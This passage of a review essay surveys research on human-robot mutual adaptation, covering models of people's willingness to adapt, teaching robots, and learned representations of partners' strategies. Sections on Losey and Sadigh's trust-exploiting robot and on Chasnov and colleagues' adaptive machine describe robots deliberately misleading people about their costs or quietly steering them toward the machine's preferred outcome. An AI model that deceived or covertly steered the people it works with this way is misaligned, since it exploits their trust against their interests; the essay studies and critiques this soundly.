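The participants' explanations account for this lopsided pattern better than the model does. One person who refused to adapt wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Another had seen HERB give way in the table task and expected it to do the same in the hallway. Both were responding sensibly to evidence about the robot. Those who adapted lacked this evidence because they had given in before finding out whether the robot would. Of those who adapted in the table task but held their side of the hallway, 29% gave a reason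 specific to the hallway, such as the convention of keeping to the right.

A fixed α cannot represent someone who refuses because she has learned that refusing works. Suppose a person values her own way at 10 and the robot's way at 7, and that she too loses a tenth of the value with each step of delay. If she knows that the robot gives way after two refusals, holding out is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to her, while switching at once is worth 7. She will refuse twice every time, and the robot's estimate of her adaptability will fall towards 0. If she knew that the robot never gave way, she would switch immediately and the same robot would rate her as highly adaptable, even though her preferences were the same.

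The commuter at the on-ramp is in the same position as the refusers. If the car's maker concluded that she had a low α, it would be mistaking something she had learned from the car for part of her character.

Nikolaidis and his co-authors suggest that people become less adaptable as they come to believe that the robot will adapt, but they leave this for others to test. They also warn that people may behave in much more complex ways when they reflect on a long history or on what their partner believes, as they do in poker. The parameter α cannot describe someone who adopts only part of what the robot shows her. One way to address these limits is to let the rule for how a person responds change over time, as Sagheb and colleagues do for drivers.

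People's willingness to adapt can also rise, as it did for the 54-year-old museum visitor in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*. If the robot had estimated his willingness only once, after the first session, its estimate would have stayed too low.

All the table and hallway results come from people who clicked buttons for a few minutes and earned between 50 cents and $1.30. They carried nothing, and a disagreement meant only one more click. Some of those who switched sides in the hallway said that it was easier or that they wanted to finish, so a high estimate of α may reflect a wish to finish as much as openness to the robot's suggestions. The four table-carrying trials were also too close together for habits to form or fade. The experiments are better evidence of how people respond to an unfamiliar robot than of how they treat one they have lived with for months.

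### When only the robot can move things

In the table task, the robot has a practical reason to give way to a stubborn partner, because the table won't move otherwise. That reason disappears if the robot can finish the job without her cooperation, as in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017). In shared autonomy, a person steers a machine and the machine adjusts or overrides her commands. The person in this study used a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles on a table, but only the arm's own movements affected the task. A planner that maximised only the task reward would have ignored the joystick.

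The researchers therefore added a penalty for disagreeing with the person. The arm earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other one, but lost 0.32 points for each step in which it was plainly heading for a different bottle from the person's. Leaving discounting aside, three steps of open disagreement deducted 0.96 points, slightly less than the extra point for the better bottle, and a fourth step would deduct more than that point. The arm gives way to the person only because of this penalty, whose size the designers chose. Without it, the arm would always go to the better bottle.

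The planner also has to estimate which bottle the person wants, since someone who pushes the joystick forward could be aiming at either. The person is likewise unsure which bottle the arm is heading for. In the model, her chance of switching to the arm's bottle is α multiplied by the probability she gives to the arm heading there. If α is 0.5 and the arm moves straight ahead, so that both bottles seem equally likely, the chance is 0.25. The penalty for disagreement shrinks in the same way. In the example in Nikolaidis and colleagues' summary of this work, the arm starts by moving straight towards both bottles to find out how the person reacts.

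In simulation, this opening led some users with α = 0 to end up with the arm's bottle, when they should always have ended up with their own. They had pushed straight ahead at first, but by the time the planner had inferred that they were stubborn, the arm was so close to its own bottle that it carried on. A robot designed to give way to an insistent person may therefore not always do so.

Fifty-one people from the local area then used a real arm. Each chose a bottle, and the researchers designated the other one as better. In the last of three trials, nine of the 16 people whose arm used the adaptability model (56%) directed it to the designated bottle, and 12 (75%) had done so at least once. Three people had therefore gone along with the arm earlier but stopped by the end, which fits poorly with a model that treats adaptability as fixed. With an arm that followed people's wishes, only two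 of 17 changed bottles. The researchers had told both groups beforehand that the arm might not follow their inputs, so the warning can't explain the difference.

Trust was higher with the adaptability model than with an arm that always went to its own bottle (p = 0.010). It did not differ significantly from trust in the arm that followed people's wishes, but those two groups had 16 and 17 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of trust. Teams scored higher with the adaptability model, but the researchers had decided in advance which bottle was better and scored teams by which one the arm reached. A higher score therefore meant only that more people had given up their first choice.

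### Telling people what to do

A robot can also talk to the person. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) returned to the table task and gave the robot two kinds of sentence. One was a command, "Let's rotate the table clockwise," and the other was meant to explain the robot's behaviour, "I think I know the best way of doing the task."

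For commands, the researchers added a second hidden number, compliance, the probability that a person switches after the robot tells her to. They kept it separate from α because people may respond differently to a command than to a push. The planner keeps a probability distribution over both numbers and chooses at each step whether to turn the table or speak. If the person neither follows the robot's movements nor obeys its commands, the robot gives way as before.

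In a preliminary study, the researchers counted how often each person switched after a disagreement or a command. Most people followed a command immediately, so the planner now starts by assuming that people will, instead of treating every value as equally likely.

The explanation works differently in the model because it changes α itself. To estimate the size of the change, the researchers had people carry the table once without speech and again after the robot had claimed to know best. Those with medium or high adaptability became very adaptable, while some of those with low adaptability did not change. The data were sparse, with only one person at an estimated α of 0.75, so the researchers pooled the neighbouring values. In this version, a person's willingness to adapt changes only in response to what the robot says, not what she has seen it do.

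The main experiment had 151 online participants. When the robot didn't speak, 60% adapted to it, close to the earlier 57%. When it gave the explanation, 79% adapted, which was not significantly more than without speech. Everyone adapted when it gave commands. Trust ratings were about the same with commands as without speech, but the researchers could not show this for the explanation. In a follow-up, they replaced the hesitant wording with "I know the best way of doing the task." With this wording, 90% adapted, not significantly more than the 79% in the main experiment, and trust didn't improve.

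Many people did not believe the robot. One wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me". The researchers suggest that people could not check the robot's claim to know best, and that making it without support may have offended them. They contrast it with a car that announces an obstacle ahead, which the driver can see for herself.

People were no better able to check the command, yet all of them followed it. Some had switched after the first disagreement, before the robot had said anything, so the command doesn't account for the whole 100%. The result is still striking, and slightly worrying. The researchers had designed the task so that the robot's way was better, and they did not test what people would have done if the robot had been wrong. They mention a study in which people followed an emergency guide robot during a simulated fire alarm, and half did so although they had watched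 it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

Later systems also choose between adapting and asking. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes an agent called MonTA that changes its own plan where it can and sends instructions only when the person has to change. Thirty-two volunteers rated its instructions in 20 scenarios and found them reasonable and consistent in nearly 75% of the scenarios, but they did not have to follow the instructions themselves. They also disagreed about when the agent should adapt and when the person should, which suggests no single setting would suit everyone.

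MICoBot, the robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), keeps a running estimate of how likely a person is to help when asked. In one run, a woman turned down two requests in a row, and the estimate fell to 0.05. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors. She agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. One run isn't enough to establish that the explanation changed her mind, but it was a more specific reason than a claim that the robot knew best.

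The adaptability model would have treated the same sequence differently, because with a fixed α the order of a person's answers doesn't affect the estimate. Starting from equal probabilities, the average α is 0.5 whether two refusals come before two acceptances or after them. Yet someone who has just begun to help and someone who has just stopped are likely to answer the next request differently.

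Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues accept that repeated tasks need a model of how people learn. Someone who sees the robot miss the door because it is facing the wrong way may turn the table round the next time without prompting. They suggest that it may then be better for the robot to let her see it fail than to try to change her mind during the task.

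## Modelling what a person learns about the robot

In the table-carrying model, a person can change only by adopting the robot's way of doing the task, and her adaptability α is the chance that she does. But people often learn from a robot without copying it. If a robot keeps bumping into a chair, the person working beside it will move the chair. To predict that, the robot needs a model of what she believes about the robot, such as what it can lift, how it moves or what it is trying to achieve.

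### A game with mistaken payoffs

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) had a person and a robot arm clear the same table several times. The robot moves bottles into one bin. The person puts two cups into another and can also move the bins or empty the bottles. The robot chooses first in each round, and the person responds. Both receive the same reward, the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round, so their goals do not conflict.

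The difficulty is that the person doesn't know two of the robot's limitations. The robot can't tell where one of the bins is, so it may push the bin with the cups off the table when it reaches for the near bottle. It also isn't strong enough to lift the far bottle when it's full of water.

The rewards form a matrix, with a row for each robot action and a column for each human action. Two rows and two columns of the published matrix are enough to show how the game works:

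| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the near bottle | 1 | 3 |
| Takes both bottles | 0 | 4 |

The person has mistaken beliefs about this matrix. If she thinks the robot always succeeds, for example, she believes both cells in the top row are 3 and both in the bottom row are 4, so she sees no reason to do more than clear the cups.

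In each round she gives the best reply to the robot's action according to her copy. After seeing the outcome, with probability *q* she corrects the row the robot has just played; otherwise her copy stays the same. (The researchers also call this probability α, but here it is the chance that she draws the right lesson, not the chance that she gives in.) She corrects the whole row even though she saw only one outcome. In the model, when the robot fails to lift the full bottle, she works out that it could have lifted an empty one. The other rows don't change, so she learns nothing about the bottle from watching the robot knock the bin off the table.

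Suppose *q* is 0.9, the value the researchers used, and there are three rounds. If the robot goes for both bottles every time, it earns nothing in the first round. The person has learned the lesson by the second round with probability 0.9 and by the third with probability 0.99, so the expected total is 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56. If the robot takes only the near bottle every time, the expected total is 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78, so it earns more by going for both bottles from the start, even though it fails in the first round.

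With only two rounds, the near bottle is the better choice, by 3.8 to 3.6, because too little time remains to make up for the failure. Over three rounds, failing first beats taking the near bottle only if the person learns quickly, with *q* above about 0.63. The full game also let the robot stand idle while the person cleared the two cups, but that earns only 6 over three rounds.

A planner that assumes complete adaptation, meaning that a person who learns anything learns the whole matrix, takes the near bottle in the first round and both bottles afterwards. It predicts a total of 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But if she learns one row at a time, she has no reason to empty the far bottle before the second round, and the plan earns only 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

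### Why the plan is cheap to compute

If the robot can see after each round whether the person has learned, its best plan once she has corrected a row is to repeat the best corrected row until the end. Suppose the robot could gain by abandoning a corrected row in round five to teach her a more rewarding one. It would have gained even more by teaching her that row in round four, when there was one more round in which to collect the higher reward. So the robot would have taught her the better row first, and a best plan never includes such a switch.

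The robot therefore has to plan only for the case in which she has learned nothing yet. If $V_n$ is the value of that case with $n$ rounds left, and $V_0 = 0$, then

$$V_n = \max_k \left[\, C_k + q\,(n-1)\,R_k + (1-q)\,V_{n-1} \right]$$

Here $C_k$ is the reward for robot action $k$ when she responds using her mistaken copy, and $R_k$ is the best reward in that row. The middle term is what the robot collects in later rounds if she learns. In the example, $V_1 = 1$, $V_2 = 3.8$ and $V_3 = 7.58$. $V_3$ is slightly higher than 7.56 because a robot that can see she hasn't learned switches to the near bottle.

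For each round, the robot calculates one number per action and takes the largest. The number of calculations is the number of actions times the number of rounds, so a robot with ten actions and three rounds needs 30.

This holds only if the robot can see whether she has learned. Otherwise, for each action, it has to track whether it has not tried the action, has tried it but doesn't know whether she learned, or knows that she learned. With *m* actions there are $3^m$ combinations, or 59,049 for ten actions. The robot can avoid this by asking her, and the researchers suggest it could also read her facial expressions.

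### What happened at the real table

Sixty people from a university campus cleared the table three times. The researchers compared the partial-adaptation planner with the complete-adaptation planner. For half of the participants, the experimenter also asked after every round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and typed into the program whether they had learned. Total reward was 42% higher with the partial-adaptation planner when the robot had to guess what people had learned, and 52% higher when the experimenter told it (p < 0.001 for the two comparisons together). Whether the robot had to guess made no significant difference.

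People learned roughly as the model predicts, though more slowly. Among those whose robot tried both bottles at the start, 73% gave the best reply in the second round, compared with the assumed 90%, and all of them did in the third. Six of the ten people whose robot had started with the near bottle left the far bottle full in the second round.

But three of the eleven people who faced the failing robot got the answer right without learning it. They emptied the bottle in the first round, before they had any evidence that they should, because they had time to spare. The experimenter also made the lesson easier to learn by telling people when the robot had failed, showing them an error message about the torque of its motors, and briefly explaining how torque depends on weight and distance.

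In simulations with a thousand random reward matrices for each length of game, the partial-adaptation planner had less of an advantage in longer games, because people eventually learned everything. If the model is right, the order in which a robot reveals its limits matters for a visitor but hardly at all for a colleague who will work with it for a year. The model also assumes that people never forget and that their copy of the reward matrix can only become more accurate, so the robot can delay a person's learning but cannot mislead her.

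### Fitting a learning rule to recordings

Knowing that a bottle must be empty is a single fact. Someone who steers an unfamiliar robot arm has to learn something less tidy, such as how far it travels for a given movement of her hand. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, describe what she believes as a set of numbers, θ, which they call her internal model. It can stand for the way she thinks the arm responds, the goal she has in mind or how she prefers to reach it. The robot's planner treats θ as part of the state, along with the position of the arm, and updates it by a learning rule:

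$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_0,\; x_0, \ldots, x_{t+1},\; u_0, \ldots, u_t)$$

The *x* terms are the positions she has seen and the *u* terms are the commands she has given. Other researchers had assumed a form for *f*, such as one in which people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Tian and colleagues fitted *f* to recordings of people learning, using a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences.

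The recordings contain movements but no beliefs, so the researchers assumed that a person's commands are close to the best ones given what she currently believes. If she wants to move the arm 10 cm and thinks each unit of command moves it 1 cm, she gives a command of about 10. If she thinks each unit moves it half a centimetre, she gives about 20. If her commands go 10, 13, 16, 18 on successive attempts, she has apparently lowered her estimate from 1 cm to about 0.56 cm. The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the learning rule, works out the beliefs it implies at every moment and calculates how probable the recorded commands would be given those beliefs. It then adjusts the network and the starting belief to make those commands more probable, and repeats.

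In principle this is very slow, because each change of belief gives the person a new best plan, so the computer would have to solve a planning problem for every moment of every recording. The researchers avoided this by treating the arm's response as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, so that they could calculate her best command directly with a formula.

The executed command is the average of the person's and the robot's. To make the robot teach, the researchers penalized it for the gap between the person's internal model and the truth, and for departing from the person's command. The best plan is then to intervene early and stop once the person understands. In simulations the robot generally did this, except that it kept intervening with a simulated learner who ignored small errors.

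The same planner can steer a person without any instruction to influence her. In another simulation, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. The robot's reward depends on getting the object to the right tray with little intervention, and doesn't include her wishes. A planner that took her goal as fixed struggled with her for a while, then carried out her commands. The planner with the learning rule pushed harder at the start, because it predicted that she would change her mind and leave it with less to do afterwards. The researchers assumed that the robot knew which tray was right. If it had been wrong, it would have steered her towards the wrong tray.

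For a test with real people, the researchers first fitted the rule to data from 12 people who learned to steer a robot arm without help. Ten others then steered the arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, aiming to trace a diamond on a table. The software made the arm lag in one direction. Each person worked once with a robot that taught and once with one that did not, with the lag in a different direction each time.

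With teaching, people's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones (p = 0.001). The robot taught by exaggerating the lag at the start to make it easier to notice. But people didn't feel they had performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the arm better (p = 0.299). The researchers think that about a minute per run was too short for anyone to notice a difference, and with ten people, only a large difference in the ratings would have been significant. The comparison covers only the runs in which the robot was teaching, so it is unknown how much of the skill would have lasted.

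One rule also describes everybody only roughly. The researchers accept that the network could fail with people unlike the 12 it learned from, all of whom had technical backgrounds. If someone has a bias that the model leaves out, such as looking only a moment ahead, the network will distort its estimates to compensate, and the robot may then influence that person in unintended ways.

### Gaining from people's trust

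A robot arm can teach someone by exaggerating a fault only if she takes its movement at face value. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) examines what a robot can gain from this kind of trust when its objective differs from the person's. The paper defines a trusting person as one who assumes that the robot acts only to do its job and never to influence her.

In their example, a person and a robot set a table in two steps, and each can bring up to two plates per step, though not at the same time. Each gains one point for every plate on the table at the end. In each step, each loses a personal weight θ times the square of the number of plates they carry. The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25, but she doesn't know the robot's. If she did, the robot would carry two plates in each step. It would score 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and she would score 4 without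 carrying any.

The robot can do better by bringing one plate, and the person infers its cost θ from that choice. A sincere robot gains 2 − 4θ from carrying two plates and 1 − θ from carrying one, so it carries just one only if θ is between 1/3 and 1. If she had thought every θ from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, her average estimate is now 2/3, more than three times the true value. In the next step she therefore brings two plates herself. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and she earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, so the robot has gained 0.4 points and she has lost two.

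Suspicion protects a person only if she already has a fair idea of the robot's costs. Someone who knows that the robot may be trying to mislead her realises that a robot with a cost as low as 1/7 would also bring a single plate. But if she starts from the same uncertainty, her average estimate is still 4/7, and she too brings two plates. If she starts out fairly confident that the robot's costs are low, seeing it bring one plate doesn't change her mind, and the robot carries all four. A trusting person with the same starting confidence is still misled.

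Losey and Sadigh also simulated a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal. A robot that planned for a trusting partner first pulled the table the wrong way. The simulated person concluded that the robot gave little weight to reaching the goal, and she took over. Both did better than with a robot that never did this. One likely reason is that she had started with far too low an estimate of how much weight the robot gave to avoiding effort, so the trick moved her estimate in the right direction. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the robot could do worse by pulling the table away than by simply pushing it.

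Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a pole on a simulated cart, which a virtual robot also pushed. Each did five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that unbalanced the pole at the start. The second robot followed a simple rule inspired by the trust model, not a plan computed from it. People steered for more of the time with this robot (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05).

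That doesn't prove that people had drawn conclusions about the robot's aims, since anyone has to work harder when something knocks the pole off balance. The survey is better evidence. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot was trying to keep the pole upright fell from 5.60 for the first robot to 3.45 for the second, although both had that aim. People were about equally sure that they understood the two robots (5.45 and 5.05, p = 0.38), so they had misread the second without realising it.

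Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much lets the patient do too little. The model doesn't address whether that would justify misleading a patient, which is a question of responsibility.

### Machines that adjust to a person while she adjusts to them

Losey and Sadigh's robot has to know the person's objective before it can exploit her. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested machines that know only their own costs and what the person does. Online participants moved a cursor left and right to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar depended on the cursor's position *h* and on a number *m*, which the machine chose and the participant couldn't see. The two had different cost functions:

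$$c_H = \tfrac12 h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac13 hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad c_M = \tfrac12 m^2 + h^2 - hm$$

Three groups of 20 people each played against a machine with a different way of updating. Putting the predicted end points into the cost functions gives the costs in this table, where lower is better:

| What the machine does | Predicted end point (*h*, *m*) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
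|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps *m* fixed | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Adjusts *m* almost instantly | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates how she responds and gives its best reply | (0.28, 0.37) | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its own rule to lower its cost | (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |

With the first group, the machine moved *m* a fixed fraction of the way towards *h* at each update, and the researchers varied that fraction from 0 to 1. When the fraction was 0, people settled at the Nash equilibrium, the point where neither side could gain by moving alone. When it was 1, the machine copied the cursor, and people learned to choose the position that was best for them given that the machine would follow. This is the Stackelberg model with the person moving first. A machine that reacts faster can thus put the person in the lead, as the cautious car did at Cooper and colleagues' one-lane bridge. Isa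 (2024) found the same shift between slow and fast machines in simulations with 64 inputs for the simulated person and 128 for the machine, and *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) also reports that the machine's adaptation rate affects where the game ends.

With the second group, the machine modelled the person. It followed a rule $m = Lh$ in one trial and added a small constant to the rule in the next. From the difference, it estimated how much *h* changes when *m* changes, then chose the best *L* for that estimate. Over ten rounds, people's responses moved towards the predicted ones, although the cursor positions did not shift significantly. The change favoured the person at the machine's expense. The machine's estimates were accurate, but it chose each new rule as if the person would keep responding in the same way, and the person began responding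 differently as soon as the rule changed.

With the third group, the machine didn't model her at all. It played $m = Lh$ for one trial, used a slightly different *L* in the next, compared its own costs and moved *L* in the cheaper direction. Each trial lasted 20 seconds, which gave the person time to settle into her best reply. For a given *L*, that reply is

$$h = \frac{22L - 10}{35L^2 - 50L + 75}$$

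The machine started at *L* = 1, where the person's best position is 0.2. That position falls to about 0.09 at *L* = 0.7 and to exactly 0 at *L* = 5/11, which also makes *m* equal to 0, the machine's ideal outcome. She still does the best she can at every step, but the machine has chosen a rule under which her best position is also the best one for the machine.

The participants ended up near this point. The machine's final costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, although its rule had not quite reached 5/11. The researchers got the same result when they started the machine from a different rule, gave it nine different targets, or replaced the cost functions with more complicated ones. In theory, the person's cost rose from 0.080 to 0.096, which is still lower than the 0.144 she would have had with a machine that never moved. She would therefore not be able to tell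 from the costs alone that the machine was steering her.

None of these machines estimates what the person wants, but some assistance robots do. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a controller that estimates how much a person cares about position. When ten people used it in a tracking task, the estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds while they took part actively and dropped quickly when they stopped. Such an estimate lets a robot help with what someone is trying to do, but Chasnov and colleagues' third machine shows that a machine doesn't need one if it only has to reduce its own cost.

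Some conditions of their experiment made the participants easy to steer. They had been playing for less than a quarter of an hour, had been told only to shrink the bar, and could not see the machine's moves on the screen. The researchers note that a person who reasoned about how the machine chooses its rule could reduce its advantage, though they saw no sign of this. The commuter at the on-ramp is in a better position to try, since she can see the car and has months to work out what it responds to.

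## Learning a person's changing strategy from data

The models described so far start from a designer's assumption about a person's thinking, such as a willingness to adapt or a mistaken belief about what the robot can lift. If the assumption is wrong, the robot's predictions will be wrong too. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) did not start from such an assumption. Their robot learns how the other party's behaviour changes from one encounter to the next, using records of its own positions, actions and rewards.

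The method, Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI), assumes that the other party follows one strategy, $z$, throughout an encounter and may choose a new one before the next, depending on what happened. The robot never observes $z$ and isn't given a list of possible strategies.

The main test was a game of air hockey between two robot arms. One arm shot the puck to the left, middle or right, and the other tried to block it. The blocker could see its own position and how far the puck had travelled towards it, but not where the striker was aiming. The researchers programmed the striker to aim away from where the blocker had last stopped the puck.

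### Learning by predicting the next encounter

LILI trains three neural networks together. The first, the encoder, turns the record of the last encounter into a short list of numbers, eight in these experiments. This list is the robot's estimate of the strategy the striker will use next.

The eight numbers have no meaning until the encoder is trained together with a second network, the decoder. At each moment of the next encounter, the decoder takes the numbers along with the blocker's position and movement, and predicts where the blocker will be a moment later and what reward it will receive. The researchers train both networks to make these predictions accurate. If the next shot is going left, only a blocker on the left will earn a reward, and the decoder can predict this only if the numbers contain "left" in some form. The encoder therefore learns to pick out whatever in the last encounter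 helps to predict the next shot, although nobody has labelled any shot as left or right.

The third network is the policy, which uses the blocker's position and the eight numbers to choose how the blocker moves. It learns by trial and error. After each encounter, the robot stores the new record, samples pairs of consecutive encounters from its records, adjusts all three networks and estimates the striker's next strategy.

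The other party's next strategy should depend on both its current strategy and what happened in the encounter. To simplify, the method gives the encoder only the record of the encounter, which usually reveals the current strategy. This works less well when the other party has a long memory. In a simulated chase, the researchers programmed a target to respond to where the robot had ended most of the last *N* encounters, and gave the encoder all *N* records. The robot's final reward was −0.72 for *N* = 1, −1.74 for *N* = 5 and −4.49 for *N* = 11. A robot that learned without estimating the target's strategy scored about −5.2. Xie and colleagues expect people to react to only a few recent encounters, but the commuter at the on-ramp may be reacting to forty mornings of encounters.

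### Why adding up encounters makes steering pay

The policy is trained to maximise the reward from all encounters together:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, z^i)\right]$$

The inner sum is the reward over the $H$ moments of encounter $i$, which depends on the other party's strategy $z^i$. The outer sum adds these rewards across encounters, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later encounters less weight. What the robot does in one encounter affects $z$ in the next, so the total includes the consequences of changing the other party's strategy, even though the formula has no separate reward for influence.

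In an air hockey example, the blocker earned 1 point for a block and an extra point if the shot was on the left. After a middle shot, the striker aimed left if the puck had ended up to the left of the blocker, and right if it had ended up to the right. The blocker could stop a middle shot and earn 1 point by standing slightly to either side of the puck. The two positions are equally good if only the current encounter counts. If the next one counts too, with $\gamma$ = 0.9, standing slightly to the right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points and standing slightly to the left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

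A robot trained to maximise this sum will also give up some reward now for more later. In the simulated chase, the target moved one step clockwise or anticlockwise round a circle, depending on whether the robot had stopped inside or outside it. A robot trained to maximise only the current encounter's reward went straight to the target each time. The robot trained with LILI deliberately stopped short or went too far, which kept the target near its own starting point. If a slight miss loses 1 point in this encounter and gains 2 points in the next, it increases the sum whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

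Against the robot striker, LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots. The learner with no estimate of the striker's strategy settled on defending one half of the table and blocked 44%, and random movement blocked 18%. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so the blocker could draw at most half of the shots to the left. It drew 41%, while the shots stayed evenly spread against a version trained only on the current encounter. The blocker earned an average reward of 1.15 per encounter when it steered the striker and 1.0 when it did not.

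The researchers also tried the robot against one expert human player, who aimed away from the previous block as the striker had. After the player practised for ten minutes, LILI without steering blocked 29 of 40 shots (73%), and the learner with no estimate blocked 18 (45%). This is evidence that the robot could predict the shots of one person following a known rule, but not that it could steer a person. The researchers didn't use the steering version because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a human's shots were imperfect. It probably learned this because the striker's next shot depended on which side of the blocker the puck ended up, so steering required off-centre blocks. COVID restrictions on laboratory access prevented a planned study with ten or more people.

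### A reward for keeping the partner steady

A robot that tries to follow every change of strategy needs a lot of data, since it must learn both how each strategy leads to the next and how best to respond to each one. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, instead trained the robot to keep its partner from changing. They added a second term to the reward:

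$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} + \beta\,R_{\text{stable}}$$

In most of their tests, $R_{\text{stable}}$ was −1 if the partner's estimated strategy had changed since the last encounter and 0 if it hadn't. The weight $\beta$ sets how much stability matters compared with the task. In one of the tasks, the robot learned to keep its partner's strategy stable when $\beta$ was at least 0.4, and did best at the task when $\beta$ was between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it neglected the task. The researchers used 0.5.

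They tested the method on seven tasks, all with simulated partners. In a driving task, the robot had to pass a slower car that would cut into whichever lane the robot had last used, but if the robot moved to the left lane early enough, the other car moved to the right in the next encounter. Only the robot with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision. In another task, a speaker directed the robot to a goal and kept the same code only if the robot had come near. The robot learned to detour toward the speaker, and it outperformed even a robot that was told the speaker's code, because that robot still had to learn what each changing code meant.

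The programmers had given each of these partners a reaction that kept it steady, but a person may not have one. Steadiness also isn't always good for the robot. A commuter who never yields is as steady as one who always does, so the stability term gives both the same score. Wang and colleagues accept that stabilising avoids long-run losses for the robot only if the partner can settle on a strategy that is at least as good for the robot as any other. In most of their tasks, all the strategies were equally good for the robot.

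### Partners who follow different rules

Both methods assume that every partner changes strategy by the same rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops that assumption. In its main example, a robot pushes four coloured blocks across a table and a person stacks them into a tower. One person puts the closest block at the bottom and another puts it at the top, so the robot has to arrange the blocks differently for each. A single tower may fit several rules, so the encoder takes the records of the last four encounters instead of one.

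In three simulated tasks, the robot trained with three partners who followed different rules. After each encounter there was a 1% chance that the partner would be replaced, and the robot wasn't told. On average, it did better in all three tasks than LILI and the method with the stability reward.

When the robot meets someone whose rule is new, it keeps its old policy fixed and continues training only the encoder and decoder. It then takes a few dozen behaviours it learned with earlier partners, uses the decoder to predict how well each would work with the new one, and carries out the one with the best prediction. The reasoning is that the robot's block-pushing skills still apply when a different person is stacking the blocks.

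Parekh and colleagues tested this version with 18 people, who each built 35 towers. The robot had a target tower that the participants didn't know. Its reward was 0 if every block was in the right place and −800 if none was. Over the last five towers, it earned more than a robot with the stability reward (p < 0.001). The other robot often left all four blocks at about the same distance, and people then stacked them more or less at random.

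The p-value makes the result look stronger than it is, because the analysis appears to count 90 separate towers (18 people times five), although towers built by the same person are not independent. The researchers also told people which rule to follow, because they feared that everyone would otherwise build from the bottom up. Six people built from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. The robot had trained with simulated partners who used the first two rules but not the third. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can identify and use a rule that a person has been asked to follow, but not that it can keep up with a person who changes her own rule or tell when she has started to resist.

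### Separating the strategy from the rule

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, used separate encoders for the partner's strategy and response rule. The first estimates the strategy from the record of one encounter. The second infers the response rule from the last four estimated strategies. Another network combines the two to predict the next strategy, giving a best guess and a range. The policy receives both, so it can choose an action that works tolerably with several strategies when the prediction is uncertain.

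In one simulation, the robot chased a hidden partner who moved around a circle by a fixed angle between encounters. Each new partner had a different angle, and the robot met about 300 of them in 30,000 encounters. The robot learned to do as well as one that could see the partner's position. LILI and the method with the stability reward did no better than a robot that always went to the centre of the circle. The researchers then stopped all learning and brought back the first five partners for 1,000 encounters each. The robot still did well, so meeting hundreds of others had not erased what it had learned about them.

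They also derived a limit on how badly the robot is likely to do with partners it has never met. If costs run from 0 to 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{cost with new partners} \;\le\; \text{average cost so far} + \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of partners met so far, and $K$ measures how far the robot's estimates have moved from its starting assumptions. For example, if $K$ is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the margin is 0.70 after ten partners and 0.14 after 300. The limit therefore guarantees almost nothing after only ten partners. It also assumes that new partners come from the same population as the old ones, which is false if the robot learns from simulated partners and then meets real drivers.

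Parekh and Losey then tested the method with people. In a virtual game of tag, the robot learned from scratch while each participant chose how to evade it. In a second study, a robot arm that had practised with simulated partners built towers alongside a person for 30 encounters, and was rewarded for matching the person's tower. In both studies, the robot earned higher rewards with this method than with the earlier ones. The tag game is the more natural test because people picked their own strategies.

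In the model, though, a partner's rule changes at random. The robot can detect that the commuter has become pushier and adjust, but it cannot represent that its own merges caused the change. Sagheb and colleagues make the related criticism that this whole family of methods treats the person's long-run way of responding as fixed.

### Learning from recordings alone

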